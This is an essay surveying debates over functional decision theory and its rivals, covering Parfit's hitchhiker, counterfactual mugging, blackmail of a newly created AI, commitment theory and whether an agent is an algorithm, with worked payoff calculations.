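A predictor can work with much less than a copy of your whole mind. Soares imagined Omega's little sister Omicron, who has reproduced only your decision algorithm. She can't tell what you would draw on a whiteboard, but she easily works out whether you would take one box. Soares therefore denies that he, the whole person, controls the past. The algorithm controls what happens after each place where it runs, and it ran in Omicron's head before he reached the boxes.

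Carlsmith replied that he identifies with his whole self. If his algorithm also ran in a squid-person ten light-years away, he would still feel that he was controlling something other than himself. They agreed that this might be partly a dispute about the word "you". But Soares's account makes the letter-holder's question harder to answer, because if she is a person wrapped around an algorithm, the algorithm's successes elsewhere are not obviously successes for her.

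### Imagining the desert from the city

Soares also denied that the hitchhiker passes up a guaranteed payoff when she pays the driver. In his view, she should imagine that if she refused, she would be dying in the desert. A critic can fairly call it crazy to imagine her location changing, but that is a dispute about what would happen if she refused. Both sides agree that she should take the better result.

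He compared her situation to being offered a choice between a cookie and a bonk on the head by someone who says you will choose the bonk. Choosing the cookie would make that statement false, so you need to know what happens in that case. In the hitchhiker's story, the answer is that an accurate driver who expects someone to refuse leaves them to die.

Real drivers make mistakes, so Soares split the problem into cases. Let w be the weight that the hitchhiker gives to the case in which the driver reasoned correctly about her. In the other case, he picked her up by luck. With the payoffs used earlier:

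Pay: −$1,000

Refuse: w × (−$1,000,000) + (1 − w) × $0

Paying is better if w is above 0.1%.

Carlsmith asked why the agent couldn't refuse and thereby put herself in the case where the driver was wrong. She is already standing in the city, so if she refuses, w must be zero. Soares answered that she does not control the driver's accuracy. He added that agents who reason as Carlsmith suggested are easy to blackmail and would pay in advance to change themselves.

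Those are good reasons not to want to be such an agent, but Parfit could accept them and still refuse to pay. Soares conceded that being "flat-out metaphysically wrong" would be a valid objection to his position, then made the same charge against CDT, which he thinks treats contradictions as real possibilities. That charge is strongest when the driver predicts perfectly. If the driver is right 99% of the time, one refuser in a hundred reaches the city, and the hitchhiker can imagine being that person without contradiction.

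### "I am an algorithm"

Scott Garrabrant, another MIRI researcher, thought that FDT had always been about the nature of the agent. In a conversation with Carlsmith and others, which Bensinger (2021) published as *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, he contrasted two views of oneself, "I am an algorithm" and "I am a physical object". He thought most decision theorists had never really considered the algorithmic view, and he read the FDT paper as an incomplete attempt to argue for it. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, agreed that this was the paper's main subject.

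Yudkowsky and Soares had instead written that FDT needs no particular view of possible worlds, and had taken no position on whether functions exist. Both accounts can be partly right. Anyone can calculate with the FDT formula without believing that she is a function, just as she can work out the best policy for a stranger. But to follow the result as advice, she needs some reason to treat the function's success as her own, and being the function would be one such reason.

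Forum writers have argued about whether the algorithmic view is true. One defended it as the only way to make decision theory well defined. This writer argued that if an AI knows its source code S, "the consequences of my doing X" can mean whatever follows logically from "S outputs X", and that nobody has an equally clear definition of the consequences of a physical object's action. A sceptic replied that algorithms seem to be abstractions for describing physical processes, and that an agent who thinks of herself as a physical object can still cooperate with her copy by following EDT. The definition also relies on counterpossibles, because S has only one output for a given input.

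### Cutting off a leg

The blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog pressed the letter-holder's question in *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, using a case more gruesome than blackmail. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor simulates you to find out whether, thirty years after waking, you would painfully cut off your own leg for no benefit. She is right 99.9% of the time, and wakes you only if she predicts that you would. Let W be the value of waking up and L the cost of losing the leg:

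Would cut: 0.999 × (W − L)

Would not cut: 0.001 × W

Being someone who would cut is better unless losing the leg is about as bad as never waking up. FDT therefore recommends cutting, even though you have already been awake for thirty years when you choose.

The case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, with waking in place of the rescue and the leg in place of the fare. But nobody gains from the loss of your leg, so you can't be giving it up out of gratitude or to keep a promise. An EDT agent who knows that she is awake would also keep her leg, so it isn't quite right to say, as some readers did, that "you are already awake" simply assumes CDT. Their reason was that a two-boxer says much the same about boxes that are already full or empty.

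Bentham's Bulldog also rejects the reply that you might be the predictor's simulation, arguing that you know you are conscious and the story can stipulate that the simulation isn't, and adding that a self-interested simulation wouldn't care what happened to the real person. On consciousness, one reader made the good point that if you can notice a difference between yourself and the simulation, and it affects your choice, the simulation is a poor guide to what you will do. On self-interest, the same reader conceded that FDT becomes somewhat incoherent for agents with self-centred values, but thought every other decision theory does too.

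The post ends by appealing to expert opinion. Its author counts no academic decision theorists who accept FDT, and asks FDT's supporters to explain why. A reader objected that this count leaves out philosophers at AI companies and research organisations outside universities, a significant share of whom accept some version of FDT.

### An AI blackmailed at the moment of its creation

Elias Schmied, who is sympathetic to FDT, thought most of this dispute missed the real disagreement. His three-part 2026 LessWrong sequence, *Decision theory and metaphysics*, first sets out a version of FDT's advice that makes no unusual claims about reality, then argues that the full theory needs such claims, and finally argues that they are true.

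The middle post, *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, uses a case designed to rule out any earlier commitment. Omega blackmails a newly created AI before it can change itself or make any plans, threatening to reveal an embarrassing secret unless the AI pays $100. Omega loses a little by making the threat, so she makes it only if she predicts that the AI will pay.

Schmied assumes that Omega doesn't simulate the AI in detail, so it can't reason that it might be the simulation. He points out that FDT is supposed to affect choices even when the predictor is right only 60% of the time. How much it affects them depends on the secret. Let q be Omega's accuracy and D the cost of exposure:

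Pay if asked: q × $100

Refuse if asked: (1 − q) × D

Refusing is better if D is less than $100 × q / (1 − q). If Omega is right 99% of the time, the AI should refuse unless exposure would cost more than $9,900. At 60%, the limit is $150. An AI that considered only what could still happen would refuse if exposure cost less than $100, so at 60% the two standpoints give different answers only when exposure would cost between $100 and $150.

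Suppose exposure would cost more than $100 but FDT still recommends refusing. Schmied sees three ways to explain this recommendation to an AI that has already received the threat.

One is that other worlds are real. The AI is in a world where Omega blackmails it, but its choice also matters in worlds where she doesn't. A reader pointed out that refusing can't stop the blackmail in those worlds, because there is none, and suggested that it instead makes those worlds "exist more" and this one less. Schmied allows that an agent could care about other worlds without thinking them real, but he considers this a formal trick because he doubts that anyone really cares about what they believe is unreal.

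Another view is that only one world exists, and refusing makes this world impossible, which means something else happened instead. Soares reasons this way when he imagines the hitchhiker back in the desert.

The AI might instead be the abstract computation itself. In that case, it can't assume that it is the physical machine being threatened, because the same computation also determines whether Omega makes the threat. Schmied thinks this view of the agent is the most natural way to understand FDT's graphs, in which the function's output is upstream of the physical world.

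All three would support refusing the blackmail, but they give different advice in counterfactual mugging, where Omega asks for $100 after a lost coin toss:

| If this is true | Newly created AI | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|
| Other worlds are real, and the agent cares about them | Refuse the blackmailer | Pay |
| A choice can make the present world impossible | Refuse the blackmailer | Don't pay, because the coin doesn't depend on the choice |
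| The agent may be the computation itself | Refuse the blackmailer | Pay if the computation still gives weight to heads |

An agent who wants to follow FDT's advice in the blackmail case and UDT's advice in the coin case therefore can't rely only on the idea that her choice makes the present world impossible.

### Using a model without believing it

Several readers denied that the AI needs to believe any of this. One compared FDT's hypotheticals to probabilities. You can give a tossed coin a 50% chance of heads without believing that the world splits in two. A CDT agent also doesn't think that the acts she imagines but never performs happen somewhere else. Similarly, an FDT agent can be certain that she exists and has received a threat without using that information when she compares policies.

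Another reader thought that someone with ordinary beliefs about reality could call an act good if it belongs to the most successful strategy. Schmied asked how refusing counts as successful for an AI that has already received the threat, since refusing leaves that AI worse off. The reader answered that the AI only has to model how Omega would respond to different strategies, and that Omega certainly exists.

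These replies show that someone can follow FDT without holding strange beliefs. They are less convincing as an answer to the blackmailed AI's question of why it should judge its act by the strategy. Schmied thinks any explanation will end up relying on an intuition about what is real. Judging the act this way may also be a basic preference about how to choose, in which case the AI could have a different preference without making a mistake.

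One commenter argued that game theory already judges whole strategies and that nobody finds this mysterious. In the commenter's example, a good poker player sometimes rolls dice to decide whether to raise or fold, and she folds if that is the result, even in a single game against an alien she will never meet again. Schmied answered that our intuitions about poker come from the fact that it is usually a repeated game.

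The example has a more basic problem. In a Nash equilibrium, a player chooses randomly between two moves only if both are worth the same to her, given her opponent's strategy. She therefore loses nothing by making whichever move the dice select, whereas the blackmailed AI loses a lot by refusing.

Blackmail itself is a better test of the argument. Suppose that exposure would cost the AI $10,000 and making the threat costs Omega $1. Omega moves first:

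| | AI would pay | AI would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Omega threatens | AI −$100, Omega +$99 | AI −$10,000, Omega −$1 |
| Omega does nothing | $0 each | $0 each |

There are two Nash equilibria. In one, Omega threatens the AI and the AI pays. In the other, the AI would refuse, so Omega doesn't threaten it. But game theorists often add a stricter test called subgame perfection, which requires a strategy to be best from every point in the game onwards, including points the players never reach. Refusing fails this test, because once the threat arrives, paying is $9,900 better. So game theorists judge whole strategies, but they also have a standard method of judging them from the player's position at each point in the game.

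### Worlds that could not exist

Wei Dai commented under Schmied's post that UDT's metaphysics had been explicit from the start, because his 2009 post allowed for every mathematical structure to be real. He agreed that FDT's presentation had played this down. He also suspected that FDT had become better known than UDT mainly for social reasons, including its publication in an academic paper.

Dai didn't think UDT's metaphysics was complete. If every possible world exists, it is easy to see why an agent might keep caring about worlds she doesn't observe. But some bets depend on facts that could not have been different. In Carlsmith's version of counterfactual mugging, a distant digit of pi replaces the coin. If the digit is odd, Omega asks you for $1,000. If it is even, she gives you $1,000,000, provided she predicts that you would have paid on odd. The digit turns out to be odd, so Omega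 asks you for the $1,000.

That digit is odd in every possible world, and Dai wrote that it seems to make no sense to say that impossible worlds also exist. His early versions of UDT do update on logical facts like this one. A later version, UDT 2, was meant to avoid this, but he found it unsatisfying.

Schmied suggested treating the discovery of a logical fact as just another experience, which could be misleading. You seem to have learned that the digit is odd, but you might be deluded. If this is ordinary doubt, we can calculate how much of it you need. Let d be the probability that the digit is really even:

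Pay: d × $1,000,000 − (1 − d) × $1,000

Refuse: $0

Paying is better only if d is above about 0.1%. Someone who had checked the digit carefully would have less doubt than that and would refuse, but an agent who is updateless about logic would pay no matter how sure she was.

Another commenter objected that this method has the agent imagine that her own reasoning has failed. Drescher had described a similar problem in *Good and Real*. A careful pedestrian who imagines crossing a dangerous road might picture a world in which cosmic rays have disrupted his judgement, which doesn't help him decide whether to cross.

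### Doing what you would have committed to

Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* offers an alternative for readers who don't want to make a claim about what the agent is. It starts from the widely accepted point that you benefit from committing yourself to refusing blackmail before anyone predicts what you will do. Since you can't foresee every such problem, Schmied suggests making one general commitment now, the "great commitment", to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. The hitchhiker who has made this commitment pays the driver because she can't bring herself to do otherwise, even though she regards paying as irrational.

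Schmied applies this to Bomb*, his version of MacAskill's Bomb case. Taking Right sets off a glitter bomb that takes hours to clean up, instead of costing $100, and Omega predicted only what you would do if you saw a live bomb in Left. If you commit to Right, you will almost certainly have to clean up the glitter. Committing to Left carries a 10⁻²⁴ chance of burning to death, which is a smaller risk than most people take to save a few hours.

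Schmied then writes out the thoughts of an agent who made the commitment and now sees the live bomb. The agent panics, curses Omega for her mistake, and reaches for Right, but he can't betray his past self. After an hour of mourning, he takes Left and dies. The scene makes his choice easier to understand than FDT's formula does, because people do sometimes die out of loyalty, but it doesn't settle whether he should take Left.

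The great commitment covers the hitchhiker, ordinary blackmail and counterfactual mugging, as long as the agent makes it early enough to affect the predictions. It doesn't help the newly created AI, which has no time to commit itself. A reader pointed out that the commitment would make an agent updateless only about things it learns afterwards. The reader partly welcomed this limit, because it avoids bizarre advice about controlling whether you exist, but thought the commitment often didn't go far enough.

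Schmied thinks the gap hardly matters for humans, since nobody has modelled our earlier selves closely enough to exploit it. It may matter more for an AI. In Soares and Fallenstein's "retro blackmail", the blackmailer has the AI's original source code, so any later commitment comes too late.

Christopher Meacham had proposed a similar rule in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010). Under his "cohesive decision theory", you should do what you *would have* bound yourself to do. Schmied considers this the closest academic relative of FDT, and thinks the two lead to the same choices if they agree about what depends on what. You need not have actually bound yourself, so Meacham's rule can imply that the new AI should refuse, if it makes sense to ask what the AI would have bound itself to do before Omega's prediction. But because the rule evaluates acts, it implies that burning to death in Bomb*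 is the rational act, a conclusion commitment theory avoids.

Carlsmith pointed out in his 2021 essay that rules like these also have to specify *when* you would have made the commitment. As a child you may have had a religion that you now reject, and you wouldn't want to follow the policy you would have chosen then. Sometimes there is no suitable moment to go back to. There may never have been a time when you knew that Omega would bet on a digit of pi but didn't know the digit, in which case the rule has you follow the wishes of someone who never existed.

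A comment on *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* objected to giving up the word "rational". The commenter thought it was more important to work out what rationality means than to make FDT's advice palatable, and too early to concede that agents should make themselves irrational.

The philosopher Kenny Easwaran commented that CDT and FDT are both right, CDT about which act is rational and FDT about which decision algorithm is rational. Newcomb's problem shows that the rational algorithm doesn't always produce the rational act. He compared this distinction to the dispute in ethics over whether to judge acts or rules by their consequences.

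Schmied disagreed, because FDT's supporters claim that the apparently irrational act is the *correct* one. He thinks they are right, and that nobody can properly discuss rationality without metaphysics. By his own account, commitment theory offers a partial substitute to people who won't accept the rest of his view.

### Whose gain counts

FDT's supporters could try to avoid metaphysics by pointing to how much better their agents do on average. *You're Not One "You"*, a LessWrong post, argues that this advantage depends on whose gains we count. In its example, which resembles the bet that Demski's colleague used against MacAskill, you win $2 on heads only if the predictor expects you to pay $1 on tails.

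The post compares this with a game for three people. Alice decides whether to accept the toss and cares equally about the other two. Bob wins $2 on heads if the predictor expects Clare to pay $1 on tails. Bob and Clare care only about themselves. If Clare is willing to pay, it is worth this much to each of them:

| | Value of Clare's willingness to pay |
|---|---|
| Alice, before the toss | 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50 |
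| Bob, if the coin lands heads | $2 |
| Clare, if the coin lands tails | −$1 |

Nobody would call Clare irrational for refusing to pay. The post suggests that you before the toss, you after heads and you after tails are also different agents, who may care about different things. If each of them cares only about their own possible futures, you can refuse to pay after tails without making a mistake. Committing in advance is then a way for one agent to deal with another who has different aims.

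FDT agents do better on average from Alice's point of view. Using that average to persuade Clare assumes that Alice's point of view is the right one, which is what the two sides disagree about. The post's author prefers EDT but admits that the argument for it is just as circular, since EDT does best by the standards of an agent who counts only the futures still open to her.

This comparison also depends on an assumption about what an agent is. Bob and Clare are different people, whereas most of us think we remain the same person when a coin lands. A defender of the local standpoint can avoid that assumption by saying only that one person may have reason to want different things before and after the toss. If she instead excuses the refusal by calling the two selves separate agents, she too relies on a metaphysical claim about agents.

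A reader replied with the symmetric version of counterfactual mugging, in which an agent who always pays ends up richer whichever way the coin lands. Even if her selves on heads and tails don't care about each other, both are better off if both are willing to pay. That makes it harder to treat them as unconnected, but it doesn't give Clare a reason to pay in the original game, where she can only lose.

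Another reply suggested that the timeless standpoint might also undermine the case for maximising expected utility. On this view, an agent should maximise expected utility because her many decisions should fit together. An updateless agent makes only one decision, the choice of a policy for every situation, so she would need some other reason to prefer the policy with the highest expected utility.
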